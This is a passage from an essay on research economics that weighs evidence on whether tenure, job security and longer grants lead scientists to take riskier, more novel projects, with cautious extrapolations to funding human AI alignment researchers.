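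A researcher who does this fails half the time, as does one who puts five eighths of full effort into a much safer project, with *r* = 0.2. The community can't tell their failures apart. If it rewarded everyone equally, nobody would work. If it gave the same reward for every publication, researchers would choose the safest projects, whose results are worth almost nothing. If it rewarded each result in proportion to its value, researchers would choose *r* = 1/3 and produce an expected value of only 0.222, because doubling a reward less than doubles its worth to them.

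An imaginary planner who cared mainly about scientific output could still reach the maximum of 0.25 by rewarding major discoveries lavishly and minor ones very little. But many researchers would end up with almost nothing after a year of hard work, and researchers would be worse off on average. Scientists largely run their own hiring, promotion and prizes, and the reward schedule that suits them best is flatter. It protects them more but lowers output to about 0.203, 19% below the maximum. In an earlier draft, Gross and Bergstrom reported 0.174 for a version of the model in which effort also raises the value of published results. They conclude that a self-governing community will reward risk too little, even when its members understand the problem.

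They have proved this only for the case in which effort affects nothing but the chance of publication. They expect it to hold more widely, but have neither a general proof nor a counterexample.

Researchers avoid risk because their colleagues can't see how hard they work. If effort were visible, colleagues could give everyone who worked hard the same reward whatever the result, and nobody would need to avoid risk. Musser suggests that scientists who billed their hours as lawyers do might have more job security and take more risks. Bergstrom, however, doesn't want anyone "counting face time" and expects most academics to agree.

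In the model, full job security therefore encourages the right amount of risk only if others can see how hard researchers work, or if researchers would work hard anyway. Otherwise, the planner offers large prizes, which lead researchers to take more risks by making their livelihoods less secure.

Gross and Bergstrom assume that all researchers are identical and that each does a single project, and they call both assumptions unrealistic. Researchers differ in ability and in their taste for risk, and someone with several projects can combine a gamble with something safer. The model also leaves out very large collaborations, where colleagues can easily see who is working. A small alignment group might be similar. Its research lead may see enough of the daily work to know that a failed project was a serious attempt, and can protect the researcher, while a funder who reads an independent researcher's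 report once a year knows much less. These points about alignment are extrapolations, because neither Manso nor Gross and Bergstrom studied alignment researchers.

### When security stops people working

The invented example can include effort too. Let *J* = 3, and let *c* be the cost to the researcher of working on either project. If she does nothing, she produces nothing, and she loses the job unless it is guaranteed. Her expected payoffs are:

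| Position | Safe project | Risky project | No work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | 3.6 − *c* | 2.2 − *c* | 0 |
| Secure | 3.9 − *c* | 4.6 − *c* | 3 |

At *c* = 1, the secure researcher gets 3.6 from the risky project and 3 from doing nothing, so she chooses the risky project. The insecure researcher chooses the safe project. Security raises average output from 0.9 to 1.6.

At *c* = 2, the risky project is worth only 2.6 to the secure researcher, so she stops working. The insecure researcher still does the safe project, which leaves her with 1.6 instead of nothing. Here security reduces average output from 0.9 to zero.

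An employer usually can't tell which kind of person it is hiring. If some researchers have *c* = 1 and the rest have *c* = 2, guaranteeing everyone's job increases total output only if more than about 56% have *c* = 1. The real proportion is unknown, but complete idleness seems to be uncommon at research universities. Cater, Lew and Pivato, in *The Efficiency of Tenure Contracts in Academic Employment*, cite a 1989 survey in which 4.7% of tenured staff at American universities that grant doctorates reported no current research and no publications in the previous two years. At other institutions the figure was 36.4%. These figures don't capture the many people who do less research without stopping altogether.

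The trial period before tenure may help. Tripodi and colleagues describe it as a difficult test that can identify people who will keep working hard regardless of incentives. But it wouldn't identify them in the invented example, because with *J* = 3 both kinds of researcher work hard while their jobs are at risk, and both have a 90% chance of passing. To separate them, the trial would have to be so demanding that only people who found the work relatively easy would stay.

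Econlib's *The Economics of the Tenure System* raises the possibility that a guaranteed job may appeal most to people who lack the nerve to take real risks, while those with the best ideas would pursue them anyway. If so, job security could make each individual bolder but still result in a more cautious group, because it attracts more cautious people.

### Why incumbents need security to hire well

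In *Incentives in Academics* (1988), the economist Lorne Carmichael modelled a university department and concluded that its members will hire the best candidates only if they themselves have tenure. This argument for tenure is unrelated to risky research.

Carmichael explains the argument in the Canadian magazine Policy Options by comparing a university to a sports team. A team's managers know the game and can pick out good young players themselves, so they can also drop older players whose performance declines. University managers can't judge young academics this way. A principal trained as a historian, for example, has little idea which young mathematician is the most promising and has to rely on the mathematicians already in the department.

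After some years, however, even an outsider can see who has been productive. If the university used this information to dismiss its weakest senior professors, anyone who helped hire an excellent young colleague would make their own dismissal more likely. Professors know that their research output will probably fall as they age and that younger people start with newer knowledge, so without tenure they would have a reason to choose someone mediocre.

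The Volokh Conspiracy's *Tenure and Faculty Self-Selection Reconsidered* (2010), a post on a law blog, objects that guaranteed contracts of ten years or so would remove much of the problem without giving anyone a job for life. It adds that professors care about their department's prestige, which a series of poor appointments would soon damage. But Econlib observes that some tenured professors still resist hiring better people, who would compete with them for standing within the department.

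Cater and colleagues object that Carmichael's model assumes output depends only on ability and stays constant with age. This makes older professors look more valuable than they are, and it leaves out the possibility that tenure makes people work less. They also ask why universities would abandon tenure if they couldn't do without it. The share of American academics who had tenure or were on track for it fell from 56.8% in 1975 to 31.2% in 2007.

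Carmichael's *Incentives in Academics* extends its argument beyond universities to any organisation whose members influence its decisions, and alignment groups partly fit this description. The employers MATS Research interviewed relied heavily on endorsements from researchers they already trusted. If those researchers feared that a newcomer would replace them, they would have a reason to withhold an endorsement. The danger is probably smaller than in a university department, because the people who run alignment groups are often researchers who can judge candidates themselves, and because a growing organisation can hire someone excellent without dismissing anyone. It would be greater in a nonprofit with a fixed budget and a director from another field.

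Cater and colleagues' explanation of tenure is harder to apply outside universities. They argue that a professor's past research continues to attract students, so a university that dismissed an established professor after a few bad years would lose those students' fees. Alignment nonprofits have no students, although a well-known researcher's old papers might help attract donors. Cater and colleagues also note that law partnerships, which offer nearly permanent positions, still remove partners who stop doing part of their job, so tenure is unusually forgiving.

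### Protection for unpopular conclusions

Supporters of tenure most often say it lets professors reach conclusions that others dislike. Carmichael makes this argument in *Policy Options* against a professor who wanted to abolish tenure to get rid of postmodernists. Carmichael replied that the postmodernists might gain control of the university and dismiss the professor instead.

Survey evidence supports this argument less than one might expect. *Is tenure justified?* (2007) surveyed 1,004 randomly chosen academics at leading American institutions about how their colleagues would respond to various dilemmas, including ones about teaching. Ceci, Williams and Mueller-Johnson argued in *Tenure and academic freedom* (2007), a reply to their critics, that tenure has many benefits but that fostering academic freedom isn't one of them. The survey measured what professors expected of each other, which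 may differ from what they would do.

A researcher with an unusual agenda needs broader protection than one with an unpopular conclusion. Colleagues may have no political objection to the work but think it is bad. A rule against punishing people for their opinions wouldn't help, because the employer could truthfully say it was judging quality. Tenure protects this researcher because the university gives up the power to dismiss professors for most judgements about quality. It also protects professors whose work really is bad.

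Companies can make similar promises. *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (2013) cites Bell Labs, the research arm of an American telephone company, as a place that encouraged originality by separating job security from early productivity. Manso mentions that firms can rely on their reputation for tolerating failure when a formal long-term contract is impractical. Such a reputation may be enough for a researcher who wants to try an odd method. It is weaker protection for one whose research suggests that the company's main product is unsafe, because the company then has the most to gain from breaking its promise. A contract guaranteeing several years' salary would protect that researcher better, because the company would have to pay even after dismissing them.

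## What researchers do before and after tenure

Tenure makes a professor's job secure on a known date, so her earlier work can serve as a baseline for her later work. If insecurity was keeping her research conventional, it should become more unusual after tenure, though she might also work less.

Nobody has made this comparison for alignment researchers. The largest study covers people who received tenure between 2012 and 2015, when very few academics worked on alignment, so applying this evidence to alignment means extrapolating from other disciplines.

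### Output, hits and new topics in 15 disciplines

Tripodi and colleagues used yearly staff lists from American universities that grant doctorates to find assistant professors who became associate professors between 2012 and 2015. They then collected each person's publications for the five years before and after the promotion. They left out the humanities, where books often matter more than articles, and particle physics, where careers are unlike those in other fields. That left 12,611 people in 15 disciplines.

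On average, these professors published more each year until just before tenure, and then their output levelled off. This happened both to people who won tenure six years after their doctorate and to people who took fourteen, so the change follows tenure rather than age. Hardly anyone stopped publishing.

Tripodi and colleagues looked for the same bend in people with other contracts. They matched the professors with graduates of similar doctoral programmes who had not won tenure by the end of the period, had moved to Britain, Germany or France, or had joined American government bodies such as national laboratories. At two large universities, they also compared professors on the tenure track with colleagues who were not eligible for tenure. Output changed smoothly in all the comparison groups. People who enter the tenure track may differ from those who don't, but the bend seems specific to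 the tenure contract.

Professors' publication rates also became more alike as tenure approached and then diverged again, which didn't happen in the matched group without tenure. This is some evidence that job insecurity makes researchers behave alike, though it concerns how much they publish, not what they work on.

Both the number of hits and the hit rate fell after tenure. Professors published their most cited paper before tenure more often than expected by chance. Among government scientists and random samples of scientists, the most cited paper was equally likely to come at any point in their sequence of papers.

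By contrast, a larger share of papers counted as novel after tenure, and a professor's most novel paper in the eleven years also tended to come after tenure. Tripodi and colleagues compared each professor's papers before and after tenure, allowing for differences between subfields, and found that the later papers were only 1.6 percentage points more likely to be novel. The professors averaged about three papers a year, so this is roughly one extra novel paper for every four professors over five years. When the researchers allowed for differences between journals instead, the increase was 0.7 points, so more than half of it seems to come from professors publishing in different journals.

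Novelty does not change sharply at tenure, and Tripodi and colleagues used their comparison groups to study output and the timing of highly cited papers, not novelty. The rise in novelty, which matters most for the claim about job security, is therefore the finding with the weakest support, and they call it a correlation themselves. One would expect a gradual rise if tenure made people bolder, because projects begun after tenure take years to reach print, but also if people's work simply became more novel with age.

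Tripodi and colleagues studied the research topics of the 8,963 professors who had at least five papers before tenure and at least five after. About two-thirds took up at least one new topic in the five years after tenure, and about one-third dropped an old one. Nearly all kept working on at least one old topic, so professors don't seem to treat tenure as a chance to start afresh.

The two-thirds figure has no baseline, and many researchers would start a new topic in any five-year period, whether or not their contract changed. More professors gained a topic than lost one, which suggests that their interests widened. But they also published more papers per year after tenure than in the early years of the tenure track, and more papers make the algorithm more likely to find a new cluster.

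Among the roughly 5,000 professors who started a new topic after tenure, papers on the new topic were more novel than papers on old topics. The new-topic papers were hits more often than old-topic papers written after tenure, but less often than those written before it. Papers on old topics also became more novel after tenure, so professors didn't have to change subject to write something unusual.

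These results describe only the moves to new topics that succeeded. The algorithm assigns no topic to a paper that shares no references with the professor's other papers, so a new line of work that produced one such paper and then stopped wouldn't count as a new topic. A line of work that produced no papers wouldn't appear in the data at all.

### Why the study of economists seems to disagree

Brogaard, Engelberg and Van Wesep (2018), in *Do Economists Swing for the Fences after Tenure?*, concluded nearly the opposite, that tenured economists take fewer risks. They collected the career histories of everyone who worked in a top-50 American economics or finance department between 1996 and 2014. Their main analysis uses the 980 they could follow from five years before tenure to ten years after.

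| | Professors in 15 disciplines | Economists |
|---|---|---|
| People | 12,611 | 980 |
| Period | 5 years before tenure to 5 years after | 5 years before tenure to 10 years after |
| Publications after tenure | Roughly level on average, but falling in 5 disciplines, including economics | Down about 30% in two years, then a further 15% over eight years |
| Definition of a hit | Top 5% by citations in its subfield and year | Top 10% by citations in its year |
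| Share of papers that are hits | Lower after tenure | 20% in the year of tenure, 15% ten years later |
| Unusual combinations of sources | 1.6 percentage points more common | Not measured |

Brogaard and colleagues found that between the second and tenth years after tenure, economists' output of papers in the most cited 10% fell by 35%, while their output in the least cited 10% rose by 35%. The fall in highly cited papers was the same among the 333 economists who began their careers at ten prestigious universities. It also persisted when every paper had at least ten years to be cited, so it isn't just that bold papers take longer to gather citations.

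Brogaard and colleagues considered whether committee work and other duties could explain the pattern. They argue that a professor with less time for research would drop her least promising projects first, which should raise her share of home runs. The extra duties should not lead her to publish more bombs.

The economists studied by Brogaard and colleagues didn't produce more breakthroughs after tenure, but the data don't show that they became cautious. Someone who takes fewer risks should have fewer great successes and fewer embarrassing failures, and these economists had more failures. That looks more like a general fall in quality, which could come from less effort or from two causes Brogaard and colleagues mention, easier topics and less promotion of papers at conferences.

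After tenure, economists published less and their papers did worse. Greater boldness doesn't explain this very well either. If they had turned to risky projects and left the failures unpublished, they would have published less, but their published papers would have been better on average.

Part of the fall in hits after tenure would happen even if nobody changed how they worked. Suppose every professor has a 10% chance of a hit in any year, and the university grants tenure only to those with at least one hit in five years. Those who get tenure will have had 1.2 hits on average in those five years, but can expect only 0.5 in the next five. Brogaard and colleagues accept that this selection affects the first two years after tenure, but it doesn't easily explain why hits kept falling for another eight.

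The same kind of selection could make novelty rise after tenure. If tenure committees dislike unusual papers, the people who get tenure will include many who happened to write few of them before the decision. Their work would then tend to become more unusual again, even if their attitudes had not changed.

Where the two studies measure the same thing, they mostly agree. Both find that economists publish less after tenure and that hits become rarer. They read this differently because Brogaard and colleagues count a risk mainly when it pays off in citations, while Tripodi and colleagues count the unusual combination whether or not anyone cites it. Giorgio Tripodi himself calls citations "an imperfect proxy" for quality in Kellogg Insight's *Is Tenure a Golden Age for Research?*

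Unusual research also has few readers who could cite it. A researcher who left a crowded agenda for one with three people would probably have fewer highly cited papers, even if her work was excellent.

The studies disagree about whether researchers take new directions after tenure. Brogaard and colleagues compared each economist's publications before and after tenure, adjusting for years since the economist had started. After tenure, economists were no more likely to publish with a new co-author, in a new journal or in a new subject area. This is a stricter test than counting researchers who take up a new topic, because it has a baseline and separates the effect of tenure from that of experience.

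The estimate for new subject areas isn't very precise, though. It is an increase of 0.9 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 2 points either way, so an increase as small as the one Tripodi and colleagues found for novelty could easily have gone undetected. The subject areas are also broad, so an economist could take up a very different question in labour economics without entering a new one. And the data cover only 51 economics and finance journals, so someone who started writing for psychologists would appear to have slowed down.

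### Fields with laboratories and fields without them

Output fell after tenure in business, economics, mathematics, sociology and political science. It did not fall in the other ten disciplines, which include computer science. Tripodi and colleagues think the difference comes from how researchers organise their work. Those ten disciplines mostly use laboratories, in which a professor raises money and works with a team of students and postdocs. In the other five, people work alone or in small groups.

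In Physics World's *Tenured scientists in the US slow down and produce less impactful work*, Tripodi suggests that teams and steady funding help laboratory scientists keep publishing. Taking up new topics also seems to help. Output on topics from before tenure rises and then falls in all 15 disciplines, but in the laboratory fields papers on new topics offset the decline.

Some of this sustained output probably comes from people who don't have tenure. A laboratory's students and postdocs still need publications for their next job, so the professor's name keeps appearing on papers even if she does less herself. Tripodi and colleagues found the same difference between fields when they counted only papers that listed laboratory professors last, the position usually given to the head of the team. But last authorship doesn't show who did the work or chose the question. Junior colleagues without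 job security may also contribute to the novelty of a tenured professor's papers.

Most empirical alignment research resembles the laboratory fields, because people who train and test models usually work in teams, share code and need expensive computing. The learning-theoretic agenda and a lot of conceptual work are much closer to mathematics. This work needs few people and little equipment, and there is no team of junior colleagues to continue it if the senior researcher slows down.

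The less encouraging evidence on output therefore applies to theorists, for whom job security might matter most. They can pursue an unusual agenda cheaply and alone, so a salary may be nearly all they need. The evidence from mathematics suggests that a funder who gave them permanent salaries should expect fewer papers. The funder couldn't tell from the number of papers whether they had taken on harder problems or lost interest. Papers on new topics after tenure were more novel in both groups of disciplines, so a fall in output doesn't mean that security had no useful effect.

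### Tenure or age

Professors' work may change after tenure simply because they are getting older. In May 2026, Haochuan Cui and colleagues published a study in *Science* of 12.5 million scientists from many fields. They distinguished novelty, which connects ideas that nobody had linked, from disruption, which replaces old ideas with new ones (University of Chicago, *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age*). As scientists age, their papers tend to become more novel and less disruptive, according to Pittwire (2026), the University of Pittsburgh's news service. The average age of the papers a scientist cites rises by about a month with each year of her career.

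This weakens the case that tenure causes novelty. If scientists in general write more novel papers as they age, American professors would probably do so around the time of tenure whether or not it made them feel free. The general pattern may also partly reflect tenure, since many of the 12.5 million scientists must have gained secure posts. Comparing professors of the same career age who won tenure in different years would help separate the effects of age and tenure. Tripodi and colleagues did this for output, and doing it for novelty would be much more useful here than another before-and-after average.

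The finding about disruption depends on a disputed measure. For each paper, the disruption index sorts later papers by what they cite:

*D = (nᵢ − nⱼ) / (nᵢ + nⱼ + nₖ)*

Here *nᵢ* is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its sources, *nⱼ* the number that cite both, and *nₖ* the number that cite its sources but not the paper itself. The idea is that a disruptive paper makes earlier work unnecessary, so *D* is 1 when all of these later papers cite the paper and none of its sources.

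Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, point out that a paper can get a positive score with very few citations. A paper with only three relevant later papers scores 0.33 if two cite it without its sources and one cites it with them. They also found that Iraq had the highest share of disruptive papers in Cui and colleagues' data, at 57.5%, followed by Nigeria at 56%. China's share was only 26.9%, although researchers in all three countries had similar average career ages. Larrègue and Gingras suggest that the index may partly reflect the habits of small or poorly funded research systems, or a preference for local references over international ones.

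*Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) suggests that earlier results based on the index, including the one about ageing scientists, may mostly reflect how far papers generalise existing work rather than whether they lay new foundations. The safest conclusion is that older scientists cite other work differently and that later scientists cite theirs differently. It is much less certain that older scientists have become less original.

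In *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas*, Packalen and Bhattacharya searched the text of nearly all biomedical papers since 1946 for new terms, rather than using citations, and recorded who used each term while it was still new. Younger researchers were more likely to build on new ideas. Papers with a young first author and a more experienced last author were the most likely to do so.

Packalen and Bhattacharya measured how quickly people adopt ideas, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the claim about job security, even though young researchers have the least of it. BioEd Online notes that the ideas might have come from someone else, and that the very newest scientists were an exception to the pattern. The ranking was based on early use of terms that later became popular, such as "polymerase chain reaction", a method for copying DNA, so using a term that stayed in one eccentric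 laboratory for thirty years would not have counted.

So a young researcher can be quick to take up new ideas and still avoid idiosyncratic ones. In alignment, this might be someone who joins a promising agenda in its first year, before it becomes crowded. Being early to something that colleagues recognise as exciting is good for a career. The success of teams that mix junior and senior researchers also suggests that a junior researcher may not need job security if she works with someone who has it, although these teams may have succeeded because of the older colleague's experience.

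Results for complete beginners depend on the measure. *Beginner's Charm* (2025) reports that teams with a high proportion of first-time authors write more disruptive papers, regardless of team size. First-time authors have almost no job security. They also have no stake in older work and may not know the field's literature well, which would affect whom they cite.

*The Longevity of Innovation* (2026) follows 87,419 scientists with careers of at least 40 years and groups them by how readily they explored new fields. Their work became less disruptive with age in every group, but the most exploratory scientists were about as disruptive late in their careers as the least exploratory were at the start. The most exploratory scientists also published less. If universities count papers when they decide on tenure, this puts them at a disadvantage when they have the most to lose.

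### The cost of changing field

Researchers who leave their old subject usually get fewer citations for the new work. Ryan Hill and colleagues call this the "pivot penalty" in *Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology* (2025). They found that the further new work departed from its author's earlier work, the less impact it had. One reviewer, in *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), praised the data but thought the benefits of changing direction needed more attention. The reviewer also thought that the timing of rewards or changes in journal preferences might explain some of the result.

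The penalty seems to conflict with Tripodi and colleagues' finding that professors' new topics did better than their old ones after tenure. But the professors may have moved only when an old topic was becoming less productive, and the study counted a new topic only if it produced connected papers. Most of them also kept an old topic, so few had given up everything they had built up.

Changing fields can put researchers at a disadvantage as early as the doctoral application. In *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, Xiang, David and colleagues (2026) studied 171,347 applications for doctoral places at a large American public university. More than a third came from people applying outside the subject of their previous degree. Among applicants with similar grades and backgrounds, an average-sized change of field lowered the chance of admission by 0.8 percentage points, from a baseline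 of 15%. That is about the same as the effect of having an undergraduate grade average 0.06 points lower on a four-point scale.

Students who had changed field also took longer to graduate. At any given time, they were about 11% less likely to finish than those who had not. Xiang and colleagues found that people who had moved further between fields were no more likely to be among the top 20% of their year for publications or citations, at least on the main measure of distance.

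The estimated penalty in admissions was about three-quarters smaller for applicants who had a referee in the new field, although this difference was statistically uncertain. MATS Research reported that alignment employers also rely on endorsements. A physicist who wants to move into alignment may therefore need a sponsor in the field more than a better idea.

A physicist who moves into alignment has to learn the field and make new contacts, even if she joins its most popular agenda. If she chooses an unusual one, she also has to persuade people who know neither her nor her kind of work. A secure job would let her get through a few unproductive years, but it wouldn't give her the knowledge or contacts she lacks.

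### Whether tenure comes too late

Tripodi and colleagues' main sample contains only people who won tenure, so it leaves out anyone who took a risk on an unusual project and lost their job over it. This omission matters for a deeper objection to tenure as a source of unusual research, which is that tenure gives freedom to people who have already shown they can do without it.

In *Unconceived Alternatives and Conservatism in Science*, the philosopher Kyle Stanford argues more broadly that professional training, peer review and dependence on grants have made science increasingly hostile to unorthodox theories. By the time a scientist has tenure, she has spent many years succeeding by conventional standards. Universities have weeded out many of those who couldn't or wouldn't do this. Those who remain have had long practice at choosing projects that reviewers like, and may no longer notice the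 pressure to do so by the time tenure removes it.

Cailin O'Connor's *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (2019) models science as a population of research groups, in which successful groups produce new ones that resemble them. Cautious groups could take over because they succeed more often, but risky groups can do well if the field rewards only its most spectacular results.

The invented projects from the last section show how risky work can spread. The safe project usually succeeds, while the risky one succeeds only 20% of the time but produces a much bigger result. Suppose two of the ten groups in a field choose risky projects, and the only vacant post goes to a student from the group with the best result. There is a 36% chance that at least one of the two risky groups succeeds, so a fifth of the groups would win more than a third of such posts on average. If each student then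 copies her old group's approach, risky work becomes more common.

O'Connor's next step reverses the result. A conservative group can give its students a project that already works, while a group that succeeded through a lucky risk may have nothing to pass on except a taste for risk. Suppose a new professor must succeed once more to keep her job, as she would on the tenure track, and has a 90% chance if she comes from a conservative group but 20% if she comes from a risk-taking one. Only about 11% of the professors who keep their jobs will then be risk-takers, down from 20% of the original groups.

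Selection can produce conventional or unconventional people, depending on whether employers want one extraordinary result or steady performance, and on whether successful risk-takers can teach others to repeat what they did. Judging tenure candidates by how many papers they publish favours steady performers.

This is a reason to expect more from security that comes early. A person who lives on savings from a technology job, or who wins a long fellowship straight after her doctorate, hasn't had to spend ten years pleasing committees. But nobody has had much chance to find out whether she does good research. Neither Stanford nor O'Connor tested these ideas on alignment researchers. The field is also young, and many of its senior people entered before it had a standard career path, so this kind of selection has had less time to affect them.

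### When governments changed the rules

The best evidence would come from reforms that made some professors more or less secure for reasons unrelated to their research. America has had several such reforms. Klein's *The Law of Tenure in the Era of Trump* describes a wave of state laws from 2015 onwards that aimed to weaken or end tenure.

Florida introduced regular reviews of tenured professors at its public universities in 2022. The economists Simon Quach and Zhengyi Yu compared Florida with nearby states and found that the share of tenure-line professors leaving its public institutions rose from about 4% to 5% a year (TaxProf Blog, *The Impact Of Post-Tenure Review On Faculty Productivity And Retention*, 2025). Productive and younger researchers accounted for most of the increase, and they left before the first round of reviews. Those who stayed did not publish more, and new recruits had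 weaker research records than earlier ones.

The James G. Martin Center's *The Florida “Brain-Drain” Study Is Flawed* (2025) argues that the increase Quach and Yu report is tiny and that the state's campaign against diversity programmes may have driven people away. The Florida Board of Governors (2025), which oversees the universities concerned, objects that Quach and Yu's paper had not been peer-reviewed and that their raw data were unavailable.

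The point about diversity programmes is reasonable, but Quach and Yu partly answer it. Departures did not rise among staff outside the tenure system at the same public universities, who lived through the same campaign. However, those staff may have found it harder to get jobs elsewhere.

Quach and Yu measured publications, citations and preprints, but not how unusual the research was, so their results can't show whether less secure professors choose safer topics. They do suggest that security affects who takes a job as well as how people behave in it. If an alignment organisation replaced permanent contracts with annual ones, its research might change because its strongest people left, even if nobody who stayed became more cautious.

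An earlier reform made tenure last longer by ending mandatory retirement for American professors in 1994. Cui and colleagues compared the United States with Britain and concluded that the change led American scientists to cite older literature. Larrègue and Gingras are unconvinced, because the difference was statistically significant only in 1998 and 1999 and amounted to about 0.3 years. References had also been growing older in both countries for decades. Even if the effect is real, it comes from professors staying on into old age, which is very different from giving a 35-year-old a secure job.

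## How grant length and renewal terms affect risk-taking

Even tenured researchers often depend on grants, which run out after a few years. A grant gives its holder some of the freedom of a secure job until she has to apply for the next one. How much risk she takes may therefore depend on how long the money lasts and what the funder looks for when deciding whether to renew. Economists have studied this among university scientists in America, Japan and Europe, but not among alignment researchers, so all the evidence below comes from other fields.

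### Longer grants mean more to people with tenure

Between October 2022 and March 2023, Myers and Tham emailed 131,672 professors at the roughly 150 American institutions with the most research funding. About 3% completed the survey, leaving 4,175 professors who did research, 59% of them tenured. The survey described hypothetical grants with randomly chosen values, from $100,000 to $2 million, and lengths, from two to ten years. From a list of five changes the grant would let them make, each professor picked the two most important.

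The table shows how many chose each option. The last two columns give the effect, in percentage points, of doubling the grant's length or size, converted from Myers and Tham's estimates.

| Change in strategy | Chose it | Twice the length | Twice the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase the size of ongoing projects | 61% | +1.2 | +1.8 |
| Pursue riskier projects | 53% | +0.8 | +1.2 |
| Increase speed | 36% | −3.9 | −1.7 |
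| Pursue projects less related to current work | 33% | +0.6 | −1.1 |
| Increase accuracy or reliability | 17% | +1.2 | −0.2 |

Everyone had to choose exactly two options, so the effects are shifts between options and sum to about zero. After a correction for testing ten effects at once, only the two effects on speed and the effect of money on the size of ongoing projects are clearly different from zero. Professors with longer grants felt less need to hurry, but on average they were no more willing to take risks.

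This average combines very different responses from professors with and without tenure. Of the traits Myers and Tham examined, tenure best predicted how a grant's length affected willingness to take risks. The effect of doubling the length was about 7 percentage points higher for tenured professors than for others. Given the average, willingness probably rose by about 4 points among tenured professors and fell by about 3 among the rest, though the fall may be noise.

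Myers and Tham conclude that job security and grant length are complements, meaning that each is worth more to someone who also has the other. Suppose an assistant professor will face her tenure decision in three years. A five-year grant and a ten-year grant both outlast the decision, so the extra five years do nothing to protect her if a project fails in the second year. A tenured professor would still have a job after the same failure, but with a two-year grant she would have no money to try again. With a longer grant, she could keep her job and fund another attempt.

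Myers and Tham randomised the grants but not who had tenure. Tenured professors are usually older and better known, and they have more resources to fall back on. Myers and Tham acknowledge that reputation or resources could explain the difference as well as job security could.

The other weakness is that professors may not do what they say they would, and randomisation removes only part of this problem. Professors who like to think of themselves as bold will exaggerate about short and long grants alike, so the comparison between the two will still be fair. But randomisation can't remove a professor's beliefs about what long grants are for. Someone who has often heard that long grants encourage risky work may tick that box without having a risky project in mind. Myers and Tham checked the professors' honesty by comparing the salaries they reported with public records, and the two mostly agreed.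 That shows the professors were paying attention, but not that they can predict their own behaviour well.

Even taken at face value, the effects are small. Funders who redesign a grant usually change its size or length by 15 to 30%, which would change the professors' chance of choosing a given strategy by only 1 or 2 percentage points. In 2015, part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research funder, introduced grants that were about 30% longer and 15% smaller than its usual ones. Myers and Tham's estimates imply that this would change the chance by about 1 point. Much larger changes might have more effect, but few funders have tried them. The median grant at these institutions lasted three years, and grants of more than six years were very rare.

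Professors also put a low price on time. In a second thought experiment, Myers and Tham described a shorter grant and a longer one, and asked how much money the longer one would need to contain to be equally attractive. They assumed that a grant of amount *A* and duration *D* is worth

*A^γ* × *D*^(1 − *γ*)

to the professor, where a larger *γ* means that money matters more relative to time. Their main estimate of *γ* was 0.77. The average short grant in the experiment was $782,000 over three and a half years. A professor with this *γ* would accept about 7% less, or $57,000, to have the same grant for a year longer. Leaving out the people most willing to trade money for time brings the figure down to between $34,000 and $54,000, so Myers and Tham give a round figure of $50,000.

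Myers and Tham think professors may care little about the length of any one grant because they expect to win others. In line with this, the professors who valued longer grants most tended to find it harder to raise money elsewhere, dislike risk more and need less equipment and staff. A funder that offered long, modest grants would therefore attract more of these professors. Myers and Tham expect this change in who applies to matter more than any change in how a given person works. If the funder wants bold research, the offer could even work against that aim by appealing mainly to cautious people.

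### The Howard Hughes investigators

The best-known evidence from real grants comes from *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011), which compares two American funders, the Howard Hughes Medical Institute and the NIH. According to the paper, the institute, a charity that supports selected biologists, tolerates early failure, rewards long-term success and lets them experiment freely. The NIH has shorter review cycles, expects grantees to deliver what they proposed and is unforgiving of failure at renewal. These terms are close to the two kinds of contract in Manso's theory.

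Howard Hughes investigators were already highly successful when the institute chose them, so comparing them with ordinary NIH grantees would have been unfair. The economists tracked the work of 73 investigators, appointed between 1993 and 1995, until 2006, according to a report on the study reproduced in Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *Make Better Science Less Limits Longer Time* (2009). They compared them with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prizes early in their careers, and with 92 who held a special NIH award for very promising projects. They gave more weight to the prizewinners whose earlier careers most resembled the investigators', and compared how each group's output changed over time.

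Compared with the prizewinners, the Howard Hughes investigators published 39% more papers after their appointment and 96% more papers in the most cited 1%. They also published 35% more flops, which Azoulay and colleagues defined as papers that did worse than the least cited paper the same scientist had written before the appointment. The investigators were also more likely to use keywords that were new to their work, which suggests they had changed direction.

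This looks more like risk-taking than the results for the tenured economists in Brogaard and colleagues' study, who had more failures but fewer successes. But the investigators also wrote more papers of every kind. If their output rose by 39% and their flops by 35%, the share of their papers that flopped hardly changed, while the share in the top 1% rose by about 40%. These shares are rough because the figures come from separate estimates. They fit a group that became more productive and did better work at least as well as they fit a group that took more risks. The change in keywords is better evidence that the investigators explored.

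Nobody can tell which feature of the Howard Hughes scheme was responsible. In the period Azoulay and colleagues studied, appointments lasted five years, about as long as a standard NIH grant today, so the forgiving renewal terms may have mattered more than the length of a single appointment. (The institute has since extended appointments to seven years.) The scheme also provided more money with fewer conditions, and the title of investigator is prestigious enough to attract good students and the attention of journal editors. A funder who copied only one of these features might get none of the benefit.

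Matching scientists on their past publications also can't account for what they were planning to do next. If the institute's reviewers were good at picking biologists who were about to try something new, those biologists would have changed direction whoever paid them.

Myers and Tham point out that these investigators were also elite scientists who mostly had tenure or were clearly on their way to it. The comparison is therefore consistent with Myers and Tham's finding that long grants encourage risk-taking among people whose jobs are safe, but it can't show how the same terms would affect someone without a job to return to.

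### How funders treat novel work by junior researchers

A long grant can only help people who win one, and two studies suggest that junior researchers find it harder than senior ones to get money for novel work.

Wang, Lee and Walsh, in *Funding model and creativity in science*, studied Japan, where professors have used both block funding and competitive project grants. Block funding was a standard research allowance, typically about $25,000 a year, that universities gave each professor's unit regardless of its past results. Reviewers awarded project grants on the strength of a proposal. Wang and colleagues surveyed scientists about how the projects behind particular papers, published between 2001 and 2006, were funded. They counted a project as competitively funded if at least a quarter of its money came from outside the institution, which was true of three quarters of the projects. Their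 main analysis covers 1,334 papers.

They measured novelty with a version of the score described earlier. To their surprise, competitively funded papers were more novel on average than block-funded ones, but junior and senior researchers showed opposite patterns. The table shows novelty relative to senior researchers on block funding, adjusted for field, team size and other differences.

| | Block funding | Competitive funding |
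|---|---|---|
| Associate and full professors | 0 | +0.60 |
| Assistant professors | +0.71 | +0.37 |

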